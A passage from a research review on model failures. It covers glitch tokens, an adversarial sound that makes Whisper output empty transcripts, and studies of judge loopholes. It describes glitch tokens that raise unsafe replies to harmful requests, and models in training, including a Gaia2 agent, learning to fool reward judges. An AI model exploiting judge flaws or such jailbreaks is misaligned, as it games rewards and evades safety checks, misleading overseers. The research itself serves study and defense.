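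Tang and colleagues also showed that the failures come from the token rather than the text it represents. The same text can usually be spelled with other tokens, so they replaced each faulty token with several normal ones, without changing the model's weights. For example, one model described a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, but correctly described an icon library when the string was split into two tokens. Replacement fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average, but this required choosing the best of several splits for each token. Applying the same splitting rule to every token fixed only 38% to 44% in the three models they tested it on.

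A faulty token can cause errors in almost any prompt that contains it, but it doesn't usually control the rest of the reply. When Tang and colleagues asked models about normal words next to faulty tokens, replacing the faulty tokens changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. There are exceptions, such as harmful requests with faulty tokens inserted. Models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of these requests, compared with 6.1% when the same text reached the model as normal tokens.

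### A sound that acts like an end-of-text symbol

Some rare tokens in a model's ordinary vocabulary have effects that developers meant to reserve for special control symbols. *Fishing for Magikarp* found that StarCoder2 treats one byte as the end-of-text token, and that a token in GPT-4o's vocabulary appears to make the model end its text.

The most thorough study of this kind of failure concerns Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech-recognition models. Whisper writes a transcript one token at a time and stops when it produces the end-of-text token, so the transcript is empty if that token comes first. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for a short sound that would make this happen when played before any recording. They found it by gradient search, so the objection about powerful searches applies here in full. The sound had no prior role in the model, unlike the end-of-text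 token it triggers.

The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, is quieter than typical speech and probably resembles static. Raina and colleagues used one set of audiobook recordings to optimize a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models. On unseen recordings, these sounds left between 97.8% and 99.7% of transcripts empty, while a random sound left none empty. The transcripts otherwise averaged about 18 words. The optimized sounds also left at least 92.4% of transcripts empty for talks, television broadcasts and other speech.

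The few recordings that the sound failed to silence were mostly long. For the multilingual medium-sized model, their transcripts averaged 43 words without the sound and 25 with it. The sound mainly deleted words rather than replacing them. When the attack succeeded, the model's first token was far more sensitive to changes in the added sound than to changes in the speech, and when it failed, the reverse was true. These findings fit the idea that the output depends on whether the added sound or the speech has the stronger effect on the model.

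Raina and colleagues call the sound an "acoustic realization" of the end-of-text token, but it doesn't seem to be a complete substitute for that token, since a complete substitute should stop the model whatever the task. When they had the medium-sized model translate French speech into English, the sound silenced only 10.5% of recordings, compared with 99.9% for the smallest multilingual model. This test changed both the language and the task, so it isn't clear which weakened the effect.

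An empty transcript is also correct for a recording without speech. The sound might therefore make Whisper respond as if nobody were speaking, which would be a learned association rather than direct access to a control symbol. Comparing the model's internal activity after the sound with its activity during real silence would help distinguish these two explanations. On present evidence, it is reasonable to describe the sound as reaching a control symbol through ordinary input, but this does not yet explain how the sound works.

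Sounds optimized for one Whisper model did not generally work on others, although Raina and colleagues could optimize one sound for several models at once. This suggests that how a sound produces the symbol depends on each model's weights, as the effect of suffixes that suppress refusal also seems to. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025), a later study of attacks that suppress transcripts, suggests removing high frequencies from the audio as a possible defense.

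### Which failures come to light

Failures that people find by chance are a biased sample. Rumbelow and Watkins's tokens became famous partly because the replies were so odd, while a token that a model only misspells attracts little notice. Researchers can correct this bias for tokens by testing the whole vocabulary, but they can't do the same for judges because there is no complete list of the inputs a judge might receive.

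Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, studied the same bias in judges. A model in training can exploit a flaw only if it produces the right string and the judge accepts it. They therefore defined a string's exposure as the number of responses per training step, times the share that contain the string, times the judge's false-positive rate for it. With 256 responses per step, a string that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 6 rewards. One that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 2, so the model should find the first string sooner, even though it fools the judge less often.

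A small model trained against seven judges exploited a flaw in 12 of 36 main runs. The first string it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. Training may therefore reveal a lesser flaw in a judge and miss its most serious one. Ordinary accuracy is also a poor guide to a judge's flaws. Of two related judges, the more accurate one accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

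For these runs, Lyu and colleagues planted the strings in the model's fine-tuning data, because only 19 of about 175,000 responses from the original model matched any of the 14 kinds of string they studied. Three control runs without planted strings showed no exploitation. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that, in a larger system, an agent learned without planted strings to fool a judge by inserting increasingly complex code into its actions. Adding a style check stopped it. Because the code varied, a test of fixed strings wouldn't reveal that failure.

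Unknown training data limits what anyone can conclude from these cases. Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often " davidjl" occurred in GPT-4's training text, or how often a grader in that text approved an unfinished solution. OLMo's training data is open, but a result for one open model doesn't show how a closed model was trained. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of similar faults in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but without access to the weights or the data, it is hard to tell whether under-trained tokens or other bugs caused them.

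Many of the models in the original reports are also obsolete. By mid-February 2023, ChatGPT had stopped reacting strangely to the 2023 tokens, though other OpenAI models had not. Among judges released in 2026, Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of 471 mathematics problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other 12 strings they tried. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% but "{" on 84.7%, so a test limited to "Thought process:" would have missed the larger flaw. Qwen3.6-35B's developers may have trained it on the openers that researchers had already published, or it may have improved for other reasons.
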